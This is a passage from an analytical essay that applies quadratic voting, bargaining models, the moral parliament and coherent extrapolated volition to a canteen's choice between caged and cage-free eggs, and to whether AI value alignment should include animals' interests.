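Casella and Sanchez tested two ways of letting people concentrate their votes. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot, on bilingual teaching, police checks on immigration status, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the four to show how much each mattered to them.

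The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two systems. One was a simple form of storable votes, an older idea of Casella's, in which people had one ordinary vote on each proposition and one bonus vote to add wherever they liked. The other was a simplified version of quadratic voting, in which people could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2, each on a different proposition. Casting one vote instead of four therefore reduced a person's total weight from 4 to 2. To make the choices matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

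Neither system changed the result of any proposition. But each group's answers provide only one election, so Casella and Sanchez randomly drew new electorates from the same participants, 10,000 times for each system, and reran the votes. They also varied how closely the simulated voters followed the theory. The table gives averages across these variations.

| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
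|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible surplus | 85% | 98% |
| Share of possible surplus under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Simulations with a minority victory that left people worse off overall | 11% | 31% |

Surplus means the improvement over deciding by coin flips, and 100% means that the side with more points always wins. Quadratic voting did better than majority rule on average, but the differences in surplus weren't statistically significant, and majority rule left little room for improvement. When a minority won, the result was worse overall almost a third of the time. In further simulations that combined both groups, that share fell to 13% for quadratic voting and 14% for storable votes.

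The voters also concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heaviest vote, but given the points they had reported, it was optimal in theory for only 24%. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting worked better in their data when everyone also had an ordinary vote on each proposition, which moves it towards majority rule. In the canteen, concentrating votes would probably help the advocates, because people who put all their votes into another favourite issue have none left for eggs.

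These votes were much closer than the canteen's. The immigration proposition lost by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting, so a slightly different sample could have reversed it. A bonus vote only doubles a person's influence on one issue, so a minority smaller than a third can't win if everyone else votes against it. Under the simplified quadratic system, the ten advocates would lose by 90 to 20, and they would win only if fewer than 20 of the ninety voted on eggs.

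### Finding the people who care

Researchers have also used quadratic voting in surveys to measure how strongly people feel. The usual method is the Likert scale, which asks people how strongly they favour or oppose something. *Who cares?*, by Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, compared the two methods in 2018 with 3,551 Americans and ten policy issues. One group used a Likert scale, a second used the same scale and was also asked how important each issue was to them personally, and a third had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies.

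The researchers then checked how well the survey answers matched what participants did. Participants could give part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could also write to their senators about the minimum wage and abortion. The quadratic survey was better than the plain Likert scale at separating people who acted on their opinions from people who didn't, most clearly for the donations. Its advantage over the scale with the importance question was smaller, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no advantage in the later tasks, which fewer people did.

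Much of the improvement came from people who would have given the strongest possible answer on a Likert scale. For example, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women, but the share of women rose steadily with the number of quadratic votes people cast on it. Animal welfare could well work the same way. Many people say they care about it, and a limited budget of votes would help show which of them are advocates.

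About 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the others, and its participants had to watch a 90-second video first. Cavaillé and colleagues point out that two people who each spend nine credits on an issue may not care about it equally.

A better survey doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias ran a pilot in Brisbane, Australia, in which residents answered either a quadratic or a Likert survey and city councillors received summaries of the results. Councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely with either survey. The slope relating the two was 0.74 for quadratic surveys and 0.71 for Likert surveys. The study had only about 25 councillors, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Councillors may also vote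 with their party regardless of survey results.

Governments have used quadratic voting for actual choices too. According to *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the Colorado House used it to consider 107 bills in 2019, and Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon used it that year for 136 proposals. Neither vote was held to decide how an AI system should behave or to settle animal policy. The closest the paper comes to an animal question is a sample screen from an existing voting tool, showing two votes against "Wildlife Conservation".

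An AI developer could still use the method fairly easily. Participants in OpenAI's public exercise could give a 10 to as many criteria as they liked. If they instead had 100 credits for all the criteria under quadratic voting, a single 10 would use them all.

Quadratic voting is harder with long lists of options. Cheng and colleagues watched 41 people fill in quadratic surveys with 6 or 24 options and found that they commonly had trouble weighing the options and managing their budgets. To help, the researchers had people sort the options into positive, neutral and negative before voting, and those who did spent more time on each option. A ballot with over a hundred canteen decisions would probably still exhaust most diners.

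### Groups that vote together

A group that coordinates can get more votes for its money by spreading purchases across its members, because the first votes each person buys are the cheapest. Its members also have a reason to buy more, since each now considers how a vote benefits the whole group. Weyl shows that a group of M people acting together buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately.

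In the canteen, suppose twelve of the ninety form a group and everybody else votes alone. The twelve count for 72 units instead of 6. With the other 78 people's 39 units, caged eggs win by 111 to the advocates' 100. If both sides organised completely, the advocates would count for 10 × 100 = 1,000 and the ninety for 90 × 45 = 4,050, so full coordination favours the larger group even when the smaller one has more at stake.

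Members of such a group are tempted to cheat. With p at ten percentage points, each of the twelve would have to spend 9 cents on votes. A member who secretly didn't would save nearly all of that and lose only about 1.4 cents in expected benefit. Weyl finds that this temptation strongly limits collusion when the two sides are evenly balanced, but does little when one side clearly has more at stake. The reaction of other voters may limit collusion most. If they suspect a group, they expect a closer result and so buy more votes themselves. Weyl estimates that if California's 100 strongest opponents of gay marriage had colluded and everyone else had known that such a group might exist, the result would have been only about 0.5% inefficient. But if nobody had suspected anything, three to seven people with extreme views might have been enough to do serious damage.

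Kaplow and Kominers (2016) point out in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that some groups are easier to hold together. Members of a church, a union or a campaign may willingly follow its advice on how many votes to cast, so nobody has to stop them from cheating. An animal welfare society could tell its members to put all their credits on cages, and a farmers' association could do the same for its side.

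Equal credits also make trading votes attractive. An advocate's tenth vote on eggs costs 19 credits. For one credit, the advocate could vote for a colleague's favourite proposal and get a vote for cage-free eggs in return. If each advocate made five such deals with different colleagues, cage-free eggs would get about 147 votes, and the remaining forty diners would have to spend nearly 14 credits each to block them. One commenter in *quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that open alliances like this are cooperation, not collusion. That seems right when both sides give up something for what they really want, although such deals favour people with many friends in the canteen.

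Selling votes for cash is harder to defend. The same discussion quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, warning that if people can sell their votes, the system turns back into one dollar, one vote. Preventing this would require a ballot so private that voters couldn't prove to a buyer how they voted. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, also treats collusion as the most worrying problem, even when everyone has the same number of points.

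### Fake accounts

One person with several accounts can do what a group does without having to trust anyone. Splitting a fixed budget evenly across n accounts multiplies that person's votes by the square root of n. For example, 100 credits buy 10 votes from one account. Split across four accounts, the same credits buy five votes from each, or 20 in total.

Fake accounts are a much bigger problem if each comes with its own credits, because a person with n accounts can then cast n times as many votes. One diner who opened eleven accounts with 100 credits each could cast 110 votes for caged eggs and outvote all ten advocates. Under majority rule, the advocates would need 81 fake accounts to win.

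Weyl estimates that in a vote the size of California's, one person would need one or two dozen false identities to do real harm if nobody expected fraud, and hundreds of thousands if everyone did. Weyl thinks the authorities would probably notice the large purchases involved even in the smaller fraud. That is plausible when the state runs the election. It would be harder for a company consulting the public online about its AI, which would have to check that each account belongs to a different person, while the canteen could use its staff list.

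### Money and equal say

When votes cost money, rich people can afford more of them. Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that this may be unjust and cite a two-part critique by the philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher.

The first is that people buy votes in proportion to what they are willing to pay, which, as with the labellers' prices, depends partly on how rich they are. This does little harm if rich and poor people want the same things in the same proportions, but it matters when they disagree. Suppose ten rich managers would each gain 4 units from cage-free eggs, while the other ninety people would still lose 0.5 each, and a dollar is worth a quarter as much to the managers as to the others. The managers would gain 40 in total and the others would lose 45, so caged eggs are slightly better overall. But each manager would pay up to $16, so quadratic voting would choose cage-free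 eggs by 160 to 45, whereas majority rule would correctly choose caged eggs.

Some economists reply that if taxes already redistribute income as well as they can, an extra dollar does about as much good for society whoever has it. Willingness to pay would then be a fair measure. Laurence and Sher doubt that any country is close enough to this ideal, and a voting system has to work in countries that are far from it.

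Their other objection is that people should have an equal opportunity to influence major public decisions. A poor citizen who loses because others could afford more votes has a legitimate complaint, even if the decision was fair and good. Giving everyone equal credits largely answers this objection, but it also means that a person with more at stake across the whole ballot no longer gets more influence than anyone else, as they could when votes were bought with money.

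### Voting out of duty

In a large election, a single vote almost never changes the result. Kaplow and Kominers give the example of someone who would gain $10,000 if their side won and has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. Voting is then worth one cent to them, far less than the trouble of turning up. Most people who vote anyway must have other reasons, such as a sense of duty.

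Voting out of duty could undo quadratic voting. By the formula for v, the person with $10,000 at stake should buy 0.005 votes. A dutiful citizen who pays a dollar for one vote casts 200 times as many, and may hardly care who wins. If enough people did this, those who follow the formula would barely affect the result, and Kaplow and Kominers think it might end up close to that of one person, one vote. In the canteen, the vote would again be 90 to 10.

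Weyl replies that people may buy votes to express how they feel, and that those who feel strongly will buy more. Quadratic voting can then work quite well, even if the number of votes people buy depends little on their chance of changing the outcome. This is plausible for the advocates, who would presumably enjoy voting against cages more than their colleagues would enjoy voting for cheap eggs. Casella and Sanchez's participants also mostly put their extra votes on the issues they had rated highest. But they were filling in a survey designed to have them use those votes, so their choices are weak evidence about who would vote in a real election.

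When everyone has equal credits and unused ones are worth nothing, diners might spread theirs evenly over the whole list out of a sense of duty. If the list had fewer than 81 decisions, this alone would give the ninety diners enough votes to defeat advocates who had spent everything on eggs.

### Who writes the ballot

When everybody has the same credits, the choice of proposals on the ballot can decide the result. Somebody who wanted to keep caged eggs could add three more animal proposals, such as ones on chicken, milk and fish. If the advocates cared equally about all four, they would cast only 50 votes on eggs, and the ninety could block them using about 0.31 credits each. The person adding the proposals wouldn't have to support them. The advocates would also have to spend credits on the foie gras proposal that weakened them under normalisation, because they couldn't safely ignore it,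 and would have fewer left for eggs. They could do the same to their opponents with proposals to charge for parking or close the canteen early.

Cavaillé and colleagues say that nobody has yet examined how changing the list of issues affects quadratic surveys. Letting people save credits for later ballots, as in Lalley and Weyl's model, would help a bit, since the advocates could wait for the vote they cared about most. The canteen could also let diners propose questions and group similar ones together. Someone would still have to decide whether caged eggs and battery chickens were one question or two. If they were two, advocates who split their credits evenly would have 71 votes on eggs instead of 100.

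## Bargaining with limited influence: coherent extrapolated volition and the moral parliament

Under quadratic voting with equal credits, an advocate could get extra votes for cage-free eggs by supporting colleagues' favourite proposals. Such trades are a side effect of quadratic voting, but they decide the result in a bargaining model, where everyone starts with the same limited influence and people give up their say on some matters to get their way on others. The best-known use of this idea is in a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do.

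### What people would want if they knew more

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). CEV is what people alive today would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider every argument, and understood and controlled themselves better. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the fridge, but would ask for lemonade if they could see that there was only lemonade inside.

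The AI would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everybody would want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it would leave those alone. Yudkowsky thinks this is far too hard to attempt with the first advanced AI.

In the canteen, extrapolation could change the numbers before anyone counted them. Some of the ninety might mind cages once they knew how caged hens live, and some advocates might care less about cage-free barns if hens turned out to be little better off there. But suppose the numbers stay the same.

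In his original proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky imagined that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might override a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also thought it should be easier to block something than to make it happen. This favours a minority that objects to a change, but it works against animal advocates if the canteen already buys caged eggs, because they are then the ones asking for a change.

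On Arbital, Yudkowsky applies the point to animals, arguing that vegans and animal rights activists shouldn't expect to have to seize control of the process to protect them. He reasons that most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. That is plausible if the AI can give people whatever they like to eat at no extra cost, but in a canteen today someone still has to pay for the eggs.

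### The moral parliament

Yudkowsky's claim relies on a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally devised for a person who isn't sure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), Bostrom imagines that each theory sends delegates to a parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and then vote. If someone gives a 90% chance to egoism and a 10% chance to utilitarianism, the egoists mostly get their way, but the utilitarians can give up influence on other issues to win on those they think matter most. The person might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction.

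With ordinary voting, the egoists would have no reason to bargain, because they could win every vote. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the model and give an example about animals. Kira is choosing between pork pie, which she would enjoy most, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Her parliament has 100 delegates:

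- 40 think that only human welfare matters.
- 30 think that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, but not that of clams.
- 10 think that the welfare of all animals matters.
- 20 think that eating pork is always wrong.

Fifty delegates consider the clams permissible, and only 30 consider the curry permissible. But the 10 who care about all animals strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry.

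Caring more doesn't get a group more delegates in the moral parliament. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person gets delegates according to its probability alone, though it could dominate the result if everyone's stakes were added up. The same limit would apply to an advocate who thought a hen's suffering mattered as much as a person's.

Yudkowsky's version replaces the theories with people, each with an equal share of influence.

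### Trading eggs for everything else

Suppose the two sides in the canteen also disagree about everything else it decides, such as opening hours, prices and music. Getting their way on all of these other matters is worth 5 units to each person. If the sides can't agree, a lottery lets one of them decide everything, and each side's chance equals its share of the population. The expected results are:

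Each advocate: 0.10 × (10 + 5) = 1.5

Each other person: 0.90 × (0.5 + 5) = 4.95

Now the advocates offer a trade in which they get cage-free eggs and the other ninety decide everything else. Each advocate gets 10 and each of the others gets 5, so everyone does better than under the lottery. All 100 delegates vote for the deal, and the canteen buys cage-free eggs.

The ninety gain very little from this trade, and it fails if they care slightly less about the other matters. If those matters are worth X units to each of them, the trade gives each of them X and the lottery gives 0.9 × (X + 0.5). The trade is better for them only if X is more than 4.5, nine times what each of them loses over eggs. If X is 4, the trade gives them 4 and the lottery 4.05.

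The advocates could then offer more. If they accepted caged eggs one day in five, each of the ninety would get 4.1 units and the deal would again be worth making. If they refused to compromise, every delegate would vote for their own side's favourite. The ninety would win by 90 votes to 10, and the advocates would get nothing, because the lottery they expected would never take place.

The delegates also have to keep their promises. If everyone else votes for the original trade, one of the ninety can vote for caged eggs and everything else instead, for a 1% chance of getting 5.5 units rather than 5. The gain is tiny, but if all ninety did this, the deal would collapse. An AI simulating the negotiations could make promises binding, while diners making the same trade over lunch would have to trust each other.

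If eggs were the only thing on the agenda, the advocates would have nothing to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe a similar case in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Jenny gives equal weight to two moral theories and must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. Under each theory, one choice matters a lot and the other only slightly. If Jenny applies their bargaining method to both choices together, she can follow each theory on the choice that matters more under it. If she applies it to each choice separately, she has to toss a coin for each.

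Newberry and Ord acknowledge that narrow decisions miss good trades, while a single decision about everything is too complicated to work out. A superintelligence might manage it, but a company that only supplies eggs can't offer the ninety anything else.

### When a minority wants to hurt people

The lottery gives advocates some bargaining power, but as Thomas Cederborg pointed out, it gives far more to people who want others to suffer. Yudkowsky accepted this objection in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Cederborg also argued that the Condorcet criterion could let a majority oppress everyone else.

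In Yudkowsky's example, 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone but themselves. Compared with nothing, this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 unit and everyone else wants it, each of them can expect this from the lottery:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Since that is worse than nothing, everyone else would let the 1% have every resource in exchange for not creating the hell. A 1% who only wanted resources for themselves could get far less, because the others would expect 0.99 from the lottery and wouldn't give up more than a hundredth of what they had.

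Vindictive advocates would do better in the canteen than kind ones. Suppose the ten also wanted to punish the ninety for eating caged eggs, which would leave each of the ninety 50 units worse off. The lottery would then be worth 4.95 − 5 = −0.05 to each of the ninety, who would rather let the advocates decide everything else in return for dropping the punishment. The advocates would accept unless the punishment was worth more than 135 units to each of them. They would then get their way on prices and opening hours as well as cage-free eggs, whereas kind advocates have to give up their say on the first two to get the eggs.

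Bluffing wouldn't work if the AI knew what people really wanted, so only sincere cruelty is a problem. Extrapolation might remove a lot of that. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but changes their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. But only a few people would need to stay cruel for the problem to remain. If the hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, one person in a thousand would be enough.

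Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from the lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### What other fallbacks would do to the advocates

Replacing the lottery would also change the advocates' bargaining power, which depends on what happens if there is no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study this with a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. In the canteen, it picks the deal with the highest value of

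(advocate's gain over the fallback)^0.1 × (other person's gain over the fallback)^0.9

where the exponents are the two sides' shares of the population. The fallbacks they consider include the lottery, a point at which each side gets its worst available outcome, and doing nothing. The table shows the result in the canteen for these and for majority rule, with all other matters worth 5 units to everyone.

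| What happens without a deal | Advocate's fallback | Other person's fallback | How often the canteen buys cage-free eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery decides everything | 1.5 | 4.95 | About 25% of the time |
| Each side gets its worst outcome | 0 | 0 | Always |
| Caged eggs stay and nothing else gets settled | 0 | 0.5 | Always |
| The majority decides everything | 0 | 5.5 | Never |

In the first three rows, the ninety get their way on everything else. The lottery is the least favorable of these three fallbacks to the advocates because the ninety already expect to win most of what they want. The original trade gives the ninety only 0.05 units more than the lottery, so they can hold out for better terms. The advocates gain from any deal that gives them cage-free eggs more than 15% of the time, so they would accept 25%.

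Under the lottery, advocates even do worse if they care more. If each of them gained 10,000 units from cage-free eggs instead of 10, the formula would give them cage-free eggs 20% of the time instead of 25%, because an advocate who barely cares about anything else will give up everything else for a small improvement on the lottery's 10%. The utilitarian sum would instead give their preference more weight the more they cared.

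Starting the bargaining from everyone's worst outcome wouldn't solve Cederborg's problem. If 1% of people want to create a hell, that hell is the worst outcome for everyone else, and they would give up a great deal to avoid it. Starting from a halt in which nothing gets decided is safer, since no group can threaten anything worse. This works well for the advocates as long as the ninety are impatient to settle the other matters. If the canteen already runs the way the ninety like, they have no reason to negotiate, and the result is the same as in the last row.

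Cederborg's own proposal gives people influence over preferences about themselves. This would stop the vindictive advocates from using the punishment as a threat, but they could still bargain over eggs.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the rule that picks the option with the highest expected value across moral theories. One of their reasons is that the results of bargaining depend on which decisions people bundle together.

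### Whether hens should depend on advocates

Every approach so far relies on the ten advocates. Adrià Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that this is too risky. Moret proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which would directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can suffer.

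Moret compares the standard proposal with two others that few people would accept. One would extrapolate only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built the AI, and the other only those of men. Although enough reflection might lead the chief executive to care about everybody and men to care equally about women, most people would not want to risk the future on that when they could include everyone from the start. Moret thinks the same reasoning applies to animals.

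Moret argues that the risk is greater for animals, since people tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them. Humans have also caused farmed animals immense suffering for the small benefit of how they taste. If men had treated women that way, people would be even less willing to rely on men's extrapolated wishes. A civilisation that disregarded animals could also cause enormous harm by spreading wildlife, and the suffering that comes with it, to other planets, or by running simulations full of suffering minds. He therefore thinks even a small chance of such an outcome is a strong reason to include animals directly, though he accepts that other considerations could outweigh it.

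Yudkowsky gives three replies on Arbital to people who ask why CEV shouldn't include all mammals. The first is that including them might be a mistake. If people would decide on reflection that mammals deserve a say, their extrapolated wishes will give mammals one, and if not, the designers will have avoided building in an error. This reply assumes that what people would want after reflection is right, which Moret doubts.

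His second reply is that caring about animals' welfare is different from giving weight to what animals would want. Extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, such as ruling over other suffering animals. This is a good objection to giving animals a vote, but Moret's proposal is about their interests. A trustee could represent a hen's interest in having space to move without asking what a superintelligent hen would want.

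Yudkowsky considers the third reply the most important, since the first two could equally justify the AI's builders in extrapolating only themselves. It is about fairness and avoiding a fight. People disagree about animals, and the designers have no particular reason to listen to a vegan rather than to somebody else, so they can give everyone an equal share of influence and let vegans use some of theirs to protect animals. Vegans may think it unjust that they have to give up influence for this, but others may think it unjust to build the protection in without that. Animals aren't sponsoring the project, allowing it to go ahead or getting angry at people who try to take over the world. They therefore fall outside what Yudkowsky calls the Schelling point, an arrangement that people can settle on because it is the obvious one.

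In the canteen, the advocates give up their say on everything else, which is worth 5 units to each of them. Suppose the 50 hens that supply the canteen each had a delegate too. The hens' delegates and the advocates would together have 60 of the 150 delegates, or 40%. The ninety would then accept the trade as long as the other matters were worth more than 0.75 units to them, instead of 4.5. The advocates might leave eggs to the hens' delegates and use their own influence on opening hours. If they didn't, the hens' interests would count twice, once through the hens' delegates and once through the advocates, which is the kind of double counting Dworkin objected to in external preferences.

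The third reply is strong advice for preventing a fight over who controls the AI, but it is a weaker account of what is fair. Yudkowsky would include babies and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because ignoring powerless living people would be unkind and partly because they will be around to experience the future. Hens are also alive and powerless, and some of them will be around too. His other reasons for including these people, such as the offence their relatives might take and the simplicity of a rule that covers everyone alive, are about keeping humans in agreement.

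He also admits that advocates could lose. In his "selfish bastards" problem, 90% of people would want a world where it was acceptable to create artificial people and hurt them, and would gain so much from it that they would outweigh the other 10% even in a parliament. His tentative solution would separately extrapolate the volition of the people who contributed to the project and let them reject the result. If they did, the AI would try again, leaving out anyone who would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This safeguard would help farmed animals only if the contributors cared about them.

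A more modest proposal may be enough for the egg case. In *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025), Moret, the philosopher Peter Singer and two co-authors argue that people should prevent harm to animals when doing so doesn't involve significant costs. A slightly more expensive lunch presumably isn't a significant cost, so the canteen would buy cage-free eggs even if nobody there advocated for animals. Somebody would still have to decide which costs are significant.

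### Who would do the bargaining

The LessWrong post *Moral Alignment* (2025) started a long argument about these questions. Its author had met Ronen Bar, who wants developers to align AI explicitly with the good of all sentient beings. The author worried that an AI aligned with humans might ignore factory farming because many humans don't care much about it.

Julian Bradshaw, one of the commenters, thought it unjust that only humans could be a source of values under CEV. Bradshaw said that if only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings in a society were human, it would be clearly wrong not to make the others a primary consideration. But Bradshaw noted that few people want their values to have the same weight as a mollusc's. Another commenter compared leaving out animals to including only Americans and hoping that they would turn out to care about foreigners.

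The commenter Habryka replied that this confuses morality with game theory. In Habryka's view, the extrapolation covers only humans because humans control what future AI systems will care about and have to cooperate with each other. Animals can matter without being included, since anyone who cares about them brings that concern with them. Habryka also saw no need to decide how much weight animals should get until people are much wiser. Bradshaw answered that this might be too late, because once an AI follows only human wishes, other beings can gain a direct say only if humans agree.

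Bradshaw, when asked, said that a mixture of half humans and half spiders would not be better than humans alone, and that the beings to include were ones more like humans. That is a reasonable limit on who gets votes, but it leaves out hens, the animals in dispute here.

Another commenter disputed the assumption that everybody would have an equal share. If people bargained over a powerful AI, this commenter expected a few powerful people, such as heads of state and employees of AI companies, to improvise a division that favoured themselves. The commenter knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by giving everyone in the world equal weight. Habryka thought that an unequal deal would probably break down into a race to build the AI first, and that simple principles like one person, one vote are easier to agree on and check. Habryka added that direct democracies already come close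 to that principle. Someone else pointed out that countries don't hold referendums on whether to fire nuclear weapons.

Another commenter defended equal shares as a way for ordinary people to resist the powerful. The commenter argued that if vegans insist on including animals, Mormons insist on including God, and others insist on including trees or their ancestors, nobody will agree and the powerful will win by default. This is a fair warning to animal advocates, who have little power. But it assumes that equal shares for humans are achievable, and a comment on the Arbital page gives a reason to doubt that. Equal weights would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and the project needs their cooperation.

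If the sceptics are right about who would bargain, the advocates' prospects depend on how many powerful people agree with them. Suppose the canteen company's managers and suppliers dominated the bargaining, leaving the ten advocates with 1% of the influence instead of 10%. The others would then accept the trade only if everything else was worth more than 49.5 units to each of them. But if advocates ran the company, the hens could do very well.
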